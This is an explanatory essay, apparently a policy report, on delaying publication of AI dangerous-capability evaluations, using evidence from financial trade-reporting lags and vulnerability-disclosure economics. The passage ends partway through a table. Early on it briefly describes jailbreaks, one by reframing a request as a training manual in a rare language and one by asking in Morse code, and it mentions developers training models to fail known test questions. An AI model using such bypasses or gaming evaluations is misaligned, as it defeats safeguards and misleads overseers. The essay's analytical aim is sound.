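# Delayed disclosure of AI evaluation results: accountability, misuse and the evidence from financial markets

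## What an evaluation report contains and who can use it

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities, usually before release, and many publish some of the results. Government institutes and independent testing groups also run such tests. Publishing the results lets outsiders check a developer's safety claims, but it can also help people who want to misuse the model. One proposed response is delayed disclosure, in which the developer or tester publishes the result, or the sensitive part of it, only after a set time or event. Financial regulators have used reporting lags for decades to handle a similar conflict, and economists have measured the effects of those lags.

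The conflict is between auditability and exploitability. Auditability is how well someone outside the developer can check that a reported result is true and complete and has been acted on. Exploitability is how much a published result helps someone cause harm or gain an unfair advantage.

### Two kinds of test

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can help with serious harm, such as building a biological weapon or attacking computer systems. Suppose a developer writes 200 questions about the kinds of failed virology experiments that a laboratory supervisor deals with every week. Before running the test, the developer decides that a score under 40%, roughly what biology undergraduates get, would rule out expert-level help. The model scores 58%. This falls far short of showing that anyone could use the model to make a weapon, but the developer cannot use this test to rule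 that out.

A red team is a group of people or programs that deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail, and a red-team finding is a weakness they discover. For example, a tester might ask a chatbot to help break into a hospital's network and be refused, then get a full answer by rewriting the request as a page from a training manual, in a language with few speakers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a real flaw that was about as simple, discovered only after release, in which a model consistently gave bomb-making instructions to users who asked in Morse code.

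Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule, are quick and cheap. Red-teaming by experts costs more and, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), reaches higher accuracy by drawing on sensitive details. Those details also make the results awkward to publish, because readers could often use a red-team finding, unlike a benchmark score, as instructions for misuse.

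### The parts of a report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests, drawn up after consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, sorts largely the same material by who can safely see it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) examines what an outside tester needs from the developer and what could leak. The table compares their reasoning. In the table, "elicitation" means the techniques testers use to draw a capability out of a model, such as better prompts, extra software tools or additional training.

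| Part of the report | Use to an auditor | Use to an exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| Headline result | A claim to hold the developer to | A hint about which model is worth trying |
| Threshold, crossed or not | A check on whether the developer followed its own rules | Confirmation that the capability is there |
| Method: number of questions, scoring, human comparison, model version | Grounds for deciding whether the score means anything | Very little, though a rival may copy the test design |
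| Test items | Evidence of how hard the test is and how close to the real threat | Hazardous details, and material for training a model to the test |
| Prompts and transcripts | A direct look at refusals, grading errors and failed runs | Working prompts with their answers |
| Elicitation techniques | Evidence that testers tried hard enough | Ways to get more out of the model |
| Safeguard weaknesses | Evidence on whether safeguards work and whether the developer repaired them | A means of attack, until a fix arrives |

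The headline result is the easiest part of an evaluation report to publish and the hardest to check. In one of the sample reports that McCaslin and colleagues invented to illustrate their standard, a model averages 47.3% under ordinary test conditions. The same model reaches 63.7% with extra software around it, more computing time and the best of five attempts. If the developer had set its threshold at 60%, the model would have been below it in the first test and above it in the second, but a reader told only "below threshold" couldn't know that the result depended on the test conditions.

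Safeguards cause a similar problem. A model that refuses every question scores zero, but that score doesn't measure what the model can do once someone gets past the refusals. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that reporting results only with safeguards on, or only with them off, is misleading. They want developers to disclose both sets of results to approved government bodies and at least a minimum to the public.

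Much of what an auditor wants to know would help almost nobody build a weapon, including the number of questions, the margin of error, how often graders agreed and how human experts did on the same test. Yet McCaslin and colleagues complain that published reports often leave out basic details of method. Their own list of reporting criteria understates the conflict between accountability and preventing misuse, because they changed or dropped criteria that reviewers flagged as sensitive. They also concede that outsiders may be unable to repeat a test even from a very detailed report, because the model version, the questions or the surrounding software may be private.

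The main disagreement is about publishing transcripts, elicitation techniques and safeguard weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum reports that many experts wanted developers to publish their elicitation techniques, but the experts did not reach a consensus. As a compromise, it suggests that developers publish the hours spent on elicitation and their general approach, and share the rest only with trusted specialists.

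How sensitive a report is also depends on the test's result. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that reports normally name the tested model, but withhold the name when the results expose a weakness that could significantly raise biological risk. It also reports that some experts think a developer claiming a model lacks a capability owes the public more detail, while one whose model has crossed a threshold may reasonably keep most of the detail private. This is a sensible way to limit harm, but it leaves the public with the least evidence about the most dangerous models. Readers who know the policy can also take an unusually thin report as a hint that the model has crossed a threshold.

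### Who exploits a report

An evaluation report can help people who want to do harm. It may contain an information hazard, which is content that helps them directly, such as little-known facts about a pathogen or a way around a safeguard. It may also pose an attention hazard by alerting them to a possibility. Attention can also spread capabilities through people who mean no harm. ARC Evals, a testing group now called METR, says that a published description of its tests on GPT-4 inspired the creator of Auto-GPT, an early program for letting a language model pursue tasks on its own. The group thought that something similar would soon have appeared anyway, and pointed to a comparable project that had developed independently.

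Commercial rivals can search the same report for trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues say competitors could copy, among other things, how a developer selects its training data and designs the software around its model. They add that a tester who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The risk of copying complicates the argument for secrecy, because a developer can have both safety and business reasons for the same omission. The Frontier Model Forum cites misuse, proprietary concerns and attention hazards together as grounds for keeping certain training data private, so an outsider can't tell which of them led to the decision.

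Developers, or the models themselves, can also learn the test, which makes the measurement less reliable. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) compares this to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one because they understood the subject and the other because they had seen the paper beforehand. Nobody could tell them apart from the mark alone. This can happen without cheating. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), developers who keep trying to improve on a popular benchmark end up with techniques that suit that benchmark in particular. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) adds that easy questions are more likely than hard ones to appear word for word in training data, so the useful signal comes increasingly from a small number of difficult questions that haven't circulated widely.

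Keeping some questions private helps, but *Benchmark Contamination* counts this as closing only one route to inflated scores. A model with web access, for instance, might still find answers during the test. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, memorised answers would tend to make a model look more dangerous than it is. It is more worrying that a developer could train its model to refuse or fumble the known questions, because the results would then be falsely reassuring.

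### Front-running, and why regulators chose a lag

Front-running means learning of someone's upcoming trades and trading before they do, at their expense. For example, a fund might need to sell one million shares, currently priced at $50. The market can't absorb them all at once, so the fund sells 200,000 a day for five days. In this example, the price falls by 50 cents for every 200,000 shares sold and rises by 50 cents for every 200,000 bought. If nobody knows the plan, the fund sells at $49.50, $49.00, $48.50, $48.00 and $47.50, and collects $48.5 million.

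Suppose other traders hear of the plan on the first morning. They borrow 400,000 shares and sell them before the fund begins, at $49.50 and $49.00, for $19.7 million. The fund's sales now start at $48.50 and end at $46.50, and it collects $47.5 million, a million less than before. After the fund finishes, the traders buy 400,000 shares at $47.00 and $47.50, for $18.9 million, return what they borrowed and keep $800,000. The remaining $200,000 of the fund's loss goes to other buyers, who paid less for their shares. *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) derives the same pattern in a formal model: when one trader has to sell, others sell as well and buy back later, the price overshoots, and the trader who had to sell gets less.

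If the traders had learned of the sale two months later, they could not have profited from it, but the fund's investors could still have used the news to judge its manager.

That difference explains much of the preference for a lag over secrecy, and the law explains some of the rest. *Form N–PORT Reporting* (2026), a proposal from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains that the Investment Company Act makes fund reports public by default. The SEC may withhold them only if it finds that neither the public interest nor investor protection calls for publishing them. Investors can use published holdings to monitor a fund, advisers can use them to guide clients, and publication narrows the gap between traders who already have the data and those who don't. The SEC admits, however, that it received limited feedback on whether people would use more frequent data in these ways. The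 US derivatives regulator, the CFTC (2010), similarly proposed real-time public reporting of swaps, with a delay for very large trades.

### Deferral, tiered disclosure and redaction

People often confuse three ways of withholding information. Deferral delays publication until a set date or event, called the release trigger. Tiered disclosure gives different audiences different amounts of detail at the same time. Redaction removes particular passages from a report that is otherwise published.

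The fund form in the SEC proposal combines tiering, deferral and redaction. A fund would send the SEC its holdings for every month within 45 days, but the public would see only those for the last month of each quarter. The public version would appear 60 days after the quarter's end, so an investment made on 1 January could stay out of view until 30 May. Some items, including certain information on derivatives, would remain confidential permanently.

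ARC Evals took a similarly mixed approach when it published its tests of language-model agents in 2023. It left out full transcripts and the more detailed accounts of what the agents did well and badly, but it invited safety researchers to request more and planned to share some unpublished material with AI companies and policymakers. It also said that it might release the missing material later if the risk proved clearly minimal or further analysis justified it. Because it did not set a date or define an event that would trigger release, outsiders could not tell whether the material was delayed or permanently withheld. The group's best guess was that fuller publication would have reduced risk on balance, but it held back because some reviewers had significant concerns.

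The Frontier Model Forum would allow details of specific weaknesses in a model to circulate more widely after a repair or after a preset time, such as 12 months. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers show any details withheld from public reports to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. The public then has to trust the body's competence and independence, but no longer relies on the developer's word alone.

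### Where the market comparison holds

The comparison works best for a safeguard weakness that the developer can repair. The repair corresponds to the fund's last sale. Publishing the finding helps attackers before the repair and much less afterwards, though the same trick may still work on another company's model. A delay also hinders only attackers who would have learned of the weakness from the report. If an attacker finds it independently, which security researchers call rediscovery, the delay may have kept only the defenders uninformed.

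Delaying disclosure works much less well for a dangerous capability. The fund finishes selling within days, but a model that can coach a novice through a hazardous experiment can still do so two months later. If the developer has released the model's files for anyone to download, it cannot take them back. In this respect, a dangerous capability is more like a fund's strategy than a single trade. Outsiders can use published holdings to work out a fund's strategy and copy it, which is called free riding. The SEC doubts that a 60-day delay deals effectively with free riding, because the strategy outlasts any single trade. It also notes that some concentrated funds may need more than 60 days just to build or sell a position, and asks whether certain funds should get longer confidential treatment, meaning permission to keep holdings out of public filings for a time.

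Delay could still help, because safeguards may improve in the meantime, or other models may make the same ability so common that the report adds nothing. But the length of the delay would then depend on how fast the rest of the world prepares, which is far harder to predict than the date of a share sale. Publishing results early is also one way to help the world prepare.

Delay may also hinder an auditor more in AI than in finance. An auditor can use trading records to establish what a fund owned on a given date. An evaluation score depends on how hard the testers tried, which is why Bowen and colleagues advise reading such results as lower bounds on what a model can do. An outsider needs the model itself to test that bound, and Charnock and colleagues stress that independent replication requires continued access to the same version after newer ones replace it. If the developer has withdrawn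 that version by the time the full report appears, the auditor cannot rerun the tests it describes.

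## Theory: when waiting reduces total harm

Keeping a weakness secret protects users until someone repairs it, but it also gives those responsible for the repair less reason to hurry. Software companies faced this problem long before AI developers did. When a researcher finds a flaw in a program, a coordinating body such as the US centre CERT/CC usually tells the vendor first and the public later. Economists have tried to work out how long it should wait before telling the public.

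### Why a deadline can beat both secrecy and instant publication

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, model a planner and a vendor. The planner sets a protected period, during which a software flaw stays secret, to minimize the total cost to society. The vendor then decides when to release a fix, and without pressure it typically takes longer than would be best for society. The planner can't write the fix but can bring it forward by threatening to publish the flaw.

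An example with invented numbers shows how the threat works. Suppose attackers who find the flaw on their own cost users $2 million a month, and publishing it before a fix would raise this to $10 million a month. The fix costs the vendor $8 million divided by the number of months it takes, so fixing the flaw in one month costs $8 million and fixing it in four costs $2 million. The vendor also bears a quarter of its users' losses, because it loses customers.

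| Policy | Fix released after | Cost of the fix | Users' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never publish before a fix | 4 months | $2.0m | $8.0m | $10.0m |
| Publish after 2 months | 2 months | $4.0m | $4.0m | $8.0m |
| Publish at once | 1.8 months | $4.5m | $17.9m | $22.4m |

Under permanent secrecy, each month of delay costs the vendor only $500,000, its quarter of the users' losses, so it works at a comfortable pace until month four. Instant publication raises the vendor's share to $2.5 million a month. The vendor rushes, but its users still face the higher rate of losses for nearly two months. The two-month deadline makes the vendor work almost as fast without exposing users to that higher rate. The vendor finishes exactly on the deadline because delay costs it little before that date and much more afterwards. Arora and colleagues also find that the fix and the disclosure sometimes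 coincide.

A deadline doesn't always help. If this vendor bore all of its users' losses, it would choose two months even without one. A deadline that is too short also backfires. With a one-month deadline, the vendor would still need 1.8 months, and the total would be $14.4 million.

Arora and colleagues also consider users who can protect themselves before a fix exists, for instance by switching off the faulty feature. These workarounds give the planner more leverage over the vendor, so the best protected period is shorter. But they can also raise the total cost, because users who protect themselves can leave the others worse off. In the model, a longer protected period doesn't always produce a better fix, although vendors often ask for more time to do the job properly.

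An AI developer that sets the delay for its own findings is both the planner and the vendor. In the example, such a developer would give itself at least four months.

### How long to wait

The example above leaves out accountability and assumes that the vendor knows exactly when the fix will be ready. The following model, whose numbers are also invented, includes accountability and makes the date of the fix uncertain.

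- h is the harm per month while the finding is public and unfixed.
- r is the harm per month while it is secret and unfixed, which comes from rediscovery.
- a is the cost per month of lost accountability, since outsiders can't properly judge the developer until they see the result.
- m is the rate at which fixes arrive. With m = 0.5 a month, the average wait is two months.

Fixes arrive at random, so the chance that a finding is still unfixed after T months is e^(−mT), where e is about 2.718. Waiting a little longer costs a per month whatever happens. It also saves h − r per month, but only if the weakness is still there, so the expected saving is (h − r)e^(−mT). At first the saving is larger than the cost. It shrinks as a fix becomes more likely, and the best moment to publish is when the two are equal:

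(h − r)e^(−mT) = a, which gives **T = (1/m) ln((h − r)/a)**

With h = 10, r = 2, a = 1 and m = 0.5, the best delay is 2 × ln 8, or about 4.2 months. The weakness then has a one-in-eight chance of still being open. The expected total harm is about 10.2, compared with 20 for publishing at once. Delaying beyond 4.2 months increases the expected harm, and a delay of more than about 16 months is worse than no delay. If a is at least as large as h − r, the developer should publish immediately.

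Because of the logarithm, the best delay depends much more on the speed of repair than on the size of the harm. Doubling h − r from 8 to 16 adds only 1.4 months to the delay, while halving the fixing rate doubles it to 8.3 months. In debates over a disclosure period, it is therefore more useful to ask how long repairs take than how bad the worst attack could be.

The formula assumes that publication doesn't affect the fixing rate, but the vendor model gives good reason to doubt this. If publication doubles the rate, the public exposure lasts half as long on average, so the effective value of h is 5 instead of 10. The best delay is then 2 × ln 3, or about 2.2 months. If publication makes fixing more than 3.3 times as fast, there is no case for waiting. Researchers have tried to measure this effect for software, and an AI developer would need a similar estimate to defend a particular delay.

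Rediscovery may also become more likely over time, as more people probe the same model. If r starts at 2 and rises by 1 every month, the best delay falls from 4.2 months to about 3.2. A company that runs its model on its own servers can change the safeguards for everyone overnight. But if users have to install the fix themselves, the harm continues until they do, so m should measure how quickly they install it.

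### Findings that nobody can fix

When the problem found cannot be repaired, as with a dangerous capability in a model that people have already downloaded, m is zero. Each month of secrecy causes harm of r + a, or 3, while each month of publicity causes harm of h, or 10. Waiting therefore reduces harm by 7 every month indefinitely.

So no disclosure date is right while h exceeds r + a. A 12-month delay would only postpone the harm by a year. Very slow repair has nearly the same result, since the formula gives a delay of 42 months when m is 0.05 and more than 17 years when m is 0.01. Permanent secrecy limits the harm but permanently gives up the accountability.

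Tiered disclosure works better for such details because it doesn't require everyone to learn them at the same time. Suppose the developer shows the details to a few vetted auditors. This cuts the harm from lost accountability from 1 a month to 0.3, while occasional leaks raise r from 2 to 2.2. The total monthly harm falls from 3 to 2.5. Tiering reduces total harm whenever the gain in accountability outweighs the added harm from leaks. Meanwhile, the developer can give the public the details of method, which are of little use to attackers.

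Financial theory suggests that it matters who gets into the upper tier. In *Who Sees the Trades?*, Garratt, Lee and colleagues (2019) study dealers who trade with one another to reduce their own risk. Publishing completed trades can make such trading easier, because dealers then have less to gain from seeking private information. But showing the trades to only some dealers can hurt the market, since the rest have reason to fear trading with someone better informed. An AI company that received its competitors' confidential results, while smaller developers and academics did not, could have a similar advantage, which is one reason to prefer auditors who don't build models themselves.

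A finding that can't be fixed can still lose its importance. For example, better screening of DNA orders would be a kind of fix for a biological recipe. Rival models may also acquire the same ability. If this raises r by 1 a month, r + a reaches h after seven months. Setting a disclosure date then makes sense again, but only because the world has become more dangerous even without the report.

### Fixed dates and event triggers

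A fixed publication date may arrive before the fix and expose users, or after it and keep the public waiting for no reason. Publishing as soon as the fix is ready avoids both problems. With the original numbers, where publication doesn't change the fixing rate, the expected harm under this rule is (r + a)/m, or 6, compared with 10.2 for the best fixed date.

However, an event trigger lets the developer control when disclosure happens. Without a deadline, it has less reason to hurry, as in the model of Arora and colleagues. If the trigger lengthens the average repair time from two months to more than about 3.4, the fixed date becomes the better rule. An event is also harder to check than a date, because outsiders may have to take the developer's word that a fix is complete. A safeguard update, for example, may block the exact prompts in a red-team report but leave close variants open.

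A common-sense compromise is to publish the results when the fix is ready or after a set number of months, whichever comes first. The deadline is useful because it gives developers who would otherwise do nothing a reason to work on a fix. If every developer worked equally hard under any rule, the deadline would only do harm, by sometimes exposing a weakness before it was fixed.

Suppose one developer in 20 ignores a finding until it becomes public, while the rest fix theirs at the usual rate of 0.5 a month. After publication, all developers fix findings at a rate of 1 a month. The best backstop is then about five months. If one developer in five ignores findings until publication, the best backstop is about two months. A developer with a good record of repairs could reasonably get a longer backstop than one with a bad record, but the record would have to be public for this to work.

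### What people do while they wait

So far we have assumed that the timing of disclosure changes a finding's effects but not the finding itself. Models of financial markets are useful here because traders behave differently when they expect a report, and the delay determines who gains from that.

Naik, Neuberger and Viswanathan (1999), in *Trade Disclosure Regulation in Markets with Negotiated Trades*, consider a dealer who buys a large block of shares from a customer and must then resell it to other traders. Jacobsen and Venkataraman (2023), in *Receiving Investors in the Block Market for Corporate Bonds*, describe the same sequence in the bond market. Suppose the dealer buys 500,000 shares and expects to resell them for $19.80 each if the purchase is secret, but for $19.50 each once everyone knows that a large investor wanted to sell. If disclosure is delayed, the dealer can afford to pay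 the customer 30 cents more per share, or $150,000 more in total.

That money comes from the people who buy from the dealer without knowing about the original sale. These buyers may also offer less or buy less because they suspect that the dealer learned something from the customer. Prompt publication removes some of that suspicion and makes it easier to spread the risk. Naik and colleagues conclude that prompt publication doesn't always make the original customer better off. Jacobsen and Venkataraman find that trade reporting helps the later buyers, but helps them less when the reports come late.

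Lyons, in *Optimal Transparency in a Dealership Market with an Application to Foreign Exchange*, concludes that risk-averse dealers would not agree in advance to let everyone see the direction of trades, because slower news gives them time to pass some of their risk to customers before prices move. This risk-sharing is a real benefit, but the dealers' preference doesn't settle what is best for anyone else. A developer's wish for a longer delay deserves the same caution, because the developer benefits from secrecy while others bear much of the harm.

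Disclosure can also change the record that auditors eventually see. *Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades* (Huddart, Hughes and Levine, 2001) starts from a standard model by Albert Kyle (1985), in which an insider knows what a share will turn out to be worth. The insider trades over several rounds alongside ordinary traders, who buy and sell for unrelated reasons. Market makers, the firms that set the price, see only the total of all orders, so the insider can hide among the other traders. The paper then requires the insider to report every trade immediately.

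If the insider's orders always followed the private information exactly, the first report would reveal all of it. But if the market trusted reports that much, an insider could place a misleading order and profit without limit from the resulting false price. Neither pattern can last, so the insider adds random noise to each order, sometimes even selling underpriced shares. Huddart and colleagues call this dissimulation.

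*Mandatory Disclosure in Oligopolistic Market Making* (Kim and Choi, 2026) extends the model and gives formulas for the noise. When many market makers compete, noise makes up (N − n)/(N − n + 1) of the variance of the insider's order in round n of N. With four rounds, it is three-quarters of the variance in the first round, two-thirds in the second and half in the third. It disappears in the last round because the insider has no future profits to protect.

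Reporting still limits the insider's gain. Suppose the true value of a share typically differs from the market's estimate by $10, and ordinary traders' orders typically add up to a net 100,000 shares. With many rounds of trading, the insider expects to make $1 million without reporting and $500,000 with it. Reporting also halves the ordinary traders' expected losses, and prices approach the true value sooner.

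The noise disappears in the last round, which suggests an argument for delay unrelated to front-running. An insider who reports only after the secret has lost its value has no reason to disguise anything. Auditors would get a clear record, but late, and the insider would keep the full $1 million. Prompt reports reduce the insider's gain but make the record harder to interpret.

AI developers could also make their records less informative. A company that had to publish every evaluation immediately might avoid the most alarming tests, or replace one clear test with several ambiguous ones. The trading model does not prove that developers would do this, and they have no exact counterpart to an insider's random trades. But a rule that requires publication without setting minimum standards for testing would allow them to.

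Outsiders may also respond to disclosure. Mele and Sangiorgi (2020), in *Trading Disclosure Requirements and Market Quality Tradeoffs*, model a market that includes professional investors who pay for their own research. When insiders' trades become public, these investors do less research, and the loss can cancel or outweigh the benefit of disclosure. In AI, independent testers might similarly stop looking for problems because they trust the developer's reports. A long delay makes this less likely, but it also gives those testers less information to build on.

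### What a report tells competitors

Evaluation results also show rivals how capable a model is, which can affect how much care they take. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a dangerous technology. Each state has a given level of capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Each unit of safety reduces the state's performance in the race by one unit. The winner deploys the technology, and the chance that this goes well equals the winner's safety level. Otherwise, a disaster hurts both states equally.

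Much depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. A performance lead of 0.2 gives the leader a 55% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and a 98% chance when it is 20. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare what happens when states know nobody's capability, only their own, or their own and their rivals'.

Knowing a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. A state that learns it is far behind has little to gain from cutting corners, and the leader can be careful without much risk of losing. If they learn that they are close, each may cut safety to get ahead. In the extreme case, where the better performer always wins and losing is nearly as bad as a disaster, the leader's safety level equals its lead in capability divided by 0.9. A lead of 0.9 therefore allows complete safety, but a leader ahead by only 0.09 chooses a safety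 level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster.

Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is safer until decisiveness reaches about 6, where a performance lead of 0.2 gives a 77% chance of winning. Complete ignorance, in which states don't know even their own capability, is never riskier than private knowledge, but a developer that tests its own models can hardly choose ignorance.

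They illustrate the argument with Cold War history. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own missiles, and by 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. The launch of the Sputnik satellite, by contrast, was a real, public demonstration by a rival only slightly ahead, and it set off the space race.

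Historical cases chosen to fit a model are weak evidence for it, and Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too much on any single model, including theirs. Still, the missile case illustrates why auditability matters. Khrushchev's claim was public, but nobody outside the Soviet Union could check it. A verified count of Soviet missiles would have shown the Americans that they weren't behind.

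For AI evaluations, the model supports delay mainly when developers are close together and a small advantage could decide the race. Otherwise, secrecy may lead a developer to imagine a stronger rival than it has. Delay may also hide a competitor's pause until every other firm has pressed on. This matters because, in the model of *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster would be willing to stop developing if their rivals stopped. When they can't reliably observe whether their rivals have stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each firm holds out hoping the other will give up first.

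*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) considers a laboratory deciding whether to warn the public about a dangerous capability. The warning helps defenders, for example by prompting them to patch software. It also suggests to a competitor that the laboratory has made progress, because advanced projects are more likely to produce dangerous findings. Advanced laboratories have the most to lose if the competitor speeds up, so they stay silent more often.

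In Ding's numerical example, 18% of advanced laboratories with a dangerous finding publish a warning, compared with 28% of less advanced ones. The competitor speeds up after 61% of warnings. Overall, the warnings lower the chance of an accident by only 0.024 percentage points. Larger rewards for reporting can make an accident more likely. In a second version with a bigger reward, 33% of the advanced laboratories and 50% of the others publish, but the competitor speeds up after every warning, and the chance of an accident rises by 0.077 percentage points.

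Ding then adds a confidential channel to the first version, so that laboratories can warn a smaller group of defenders without the competitor finding out. About a third of the advanced laboratories that report now do so confidentially, and the competitor speeds up after only 8% of the remaining public warnings. Overall reporting increases to 31% of advanced laboratories and 33% of the others. The reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold, to 0.159 points.

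These percentages follow from numbers that Ding chose, so they aren't estimates of how often real laboratories hide findings. The comparison between them is more informative, because it shows how tiered disclosure could lead laboratories to share warnings that they would hide under a public-only system. Tiered disclosure requires a channel that doesn't leak to competitors. The example also assumes that confidential warnings provide two-thirds as much protection as public ones, which is plausible when a few companies can patch the affected software. If millions of users had to protect themselves, a private warning to a few specialists would provide much less protection.

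## Trade reports: what happened when regulators changed the delay

Dealers have long told regulators that publishing large trades too soon makes them more expensive for customers. Economic models show how this could happen, but not how large the effect is. Exchanges and regulators have changed their publication rules many times, sometimes for only part of a market, so economists can compare trades made under different rules.

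### Why dealers want large trades published late

A dealer who has bought a large block expects to resell it for less once other traders know about the purchase, as in the model by Naik and colleagues. Dealers say that without a delay they would have to charge customers for this risk or turn large trades away. Bond dealers also protect themselves by hedging, for example by selling a similar bond. Bakopoulou and Scheicher, who compare US and European rules on government bonds, report the industry's complaint that early publication makes hedging harder.

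Saporta, Trebeschi and Vila (1999), in *Price formation and transparency on the London Stock Exchange*, describe two replies to the dealers. One is that delay may slow the spread of information without making trading any cheaper. The other is that the official delay may hardly matter, because dealers can arrange their own. In London, a dealer could offer a customer a "protected" trade, which gave the customer a chance of a better price and the dealer time to find buyers before booking the trade. The official delay began only when the dealer booked it.

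A doctoral thesis, *Market transparency and intraday trade behaviour in the London Stock Exchange*, found that dealers used protection to delay publication, and that how much they did so depended on the rules in force. An AI developer could similarly get round a 90-day disclosure rule by taking months to declare a finding confirmed.

### London: shorter delays, no measurable cost

*Transparency and liquidity* (Gemmill, 1996) studied 5,987 block trades on the London Stock Exchange under three disclosure rules. The exchange published trades immediately in 1987–88, after 24 hours in 1989–90 and after 90 minutes in 1991–92. Gemmill compared how fast prices settled at a new level after a block trade. He also compared the spread, which is the gap between the price at which dealers sell a share and the lower price at which they buy it. Investors pay the spread to trade at once, so we would expect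 dealers who face more risk to widen it.

Prices reached their new level quickly under all three rules. Spreads differed from year to year, but they followed market volatility more closely than the speed of publication. Gemmill concluded that the delays had not made the market more liquid, that is, easier or cheaper to trade in.

Prices responded quickly even to trades that nobody had published. Frino, Galati and Gerace (2022), in *Reporting delays and the information content of off-market trades*, find the same pattern in futures. They suggest that news of a trade can leak despite a publication delay, because dealers approach possible buyers before the trade and begin reselling soon after it.

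Gemmill compared different years, so other changes in the market could have hidden an effect. Saporta and colleagues point out that both he and an earlier researcher, Francis Breedon, found some support for the dealers' case. Under the longest delay, spreads on large trades were on average narrower relative to those on small trades. But the pattern reversed in 1990, and Gemmill attributed it to volatility.

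The exchange tightened its rules again on 1 January 1996. It measured trades against a share's "normal market size", about 2.5% of its average daily volume. Until then, trades of more than three times normal size had stayed secret for 90 minutes. Under the new rule, only customer trades of more than six times normal size could be kept secret, and only for 60 minutes. For a share with a daily volume of one million, a customer's sale of 100,000 shares would have stayed secret for 90 minutes in December but would have been published without delay in January.

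*The Proof of the Pudding* (Board and Sutcliffe, 2000) compared 60 large, medium and small companies before and after this change. It found much more transparency and no harm to trading volume or spreads.

Saporta and colleagues examined seven companies in more detail, using about 97,000 trades from October 1995 to March 1996. If the dealers were right, spreads should have widened on trades of three to six times normal size, which were no longer published with a delay. For five of the companies, the spread on these trades did not change significantly. For the other two it fell, from 2.33 to 1.43 pence and from 0.84 to 0.62 pence. Those two shares had also become less volatile, so the new rule probably didn't cause the fall.

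Trades above six times normal size became less common in six of the seven companies, even though customers could have kept the delay by making their trades larger.

These results are reassuring but limited. In six of the seven companies, the trades that lost their delay made up less than 4% of all trades, so a modest increase in their cost could have gone unnoticed. The old delay may also have been too short to help dealers much. Saporta and colleagues cite an estimate that London dealers took an average of 2.5 trading days to halve an unwanted position. At that pace, a dealer would get rid of only about 5% of a block in 90 minutes and about a quarter in a trading day.

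Dealers did shed their very largest positions faster than this. Board and Sutcliffe (1996), in *Trade Transparency and the London Stock Exchange*, describe the delay as time for dealers to shed such positions. But according to Saporta and colleagues, Board and Sutcliffe reported in a 1995 summary that dealers did not use all the time they had.

The 1996 reform also did not change the longest delay. Trades of more than 75 times normal size, or nearly two days' volume, could still stay secret for up to five days. The London studies therefore provide little evidence about these trades, for which dealers had the best case for delay.

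### Futures: who stops trading when the delay ends

Frino and colleagues studied a rule change at ICE, an exchange that lets traders agree large deals in FTSE 100 index futures privately and report them afterwards. Until February 2018, traders could delay reporting any deal of more than 500 contracts by up to an hour. On 19 February, ICE raised the threshold to 3,328 contracts. Deals between the two thresholds lost their delay, while larger deals kept it and could serve as a control group.

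Frino and colleagues began with 12,912 deals made between August 2017 and August 2018. They kept 3,466 after removing those that probably carried no information, such as routine replacements of expiring contracts. Deals priced above the market were probably started by a buyer, and those priced below it by a seller. The table gives the average price change from 90 minutes before the report to 30 minutes after it, which covers both the deal and its publication.

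| Type of deal | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases that lost the delay | +0.075% | +0.002% |
| Purchases that kept the delay | +0.107% | +0.129% |
| Sales that lost the delay | −0.087% | −0.027% |
| Sales that kept the delay | −0.125% | −0.125% |

A lasting price rise after a purchase suggests that the buyer knew something the market didn't. This sign of private information almost disappeared for purchases that could no longer be reported late, and shrank by about two-thirds for sales. Frino and colleagues conclude that informed traders stopped using these deals once they had to disclose them immediately. The number of deals in the affected group also fell by 19%, compared with 10% in the control group.

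The control group is small, with 64 to 79 deals in each cell of the table. A rough calculation from the published t-statistics suggests that the price effect of purchases fell by 0.095 percentage points relative to the control group, about three times the standard error (the typical size of a chance error in such an estimate). The effect of sales shrank by 0.060 points, only about 1.6 times the standard error, so this change could easily be due to chance.

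Frino and colleagues think the delay may have made prices more accurate overall because it rewarded traders for finding information. The market learned that information an hour late, but without the delay, some traders might never have looked for it. However, traders with private information make money partly from investors who trade at the old price during that hour, so more accurate prices overall can come at those investors' expense.

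Outside testers of AI models might also look for fewer weaknesses if they had to publish each one immediately and lost the chance to sell it to the developer. The futures study shows that this can happen in a market where information earns money within minutes. We can't infer from it how testers would behave when their rewards are salaries, reputation or a safer product.

### US corporate bonds: from secrecy to publication

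In London and at ICE, regulators changed the length of a delay, but most US corporate bond trades had never been made public at all. In July 2002 the industry's regulator, NASD (now FINRA), started a reporting system called TRACE. Dealers had to report every corporate bond trade, but at first the public saw only trades in the largest and safest issues. Dealers had warned that publication would do the most damage to risky and rarely traded bonds, so the regulator added those last.

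| Start of publication | Bonds added |
|---|---|
| July 2002 | Investment-grade issues of at least $1 billion |
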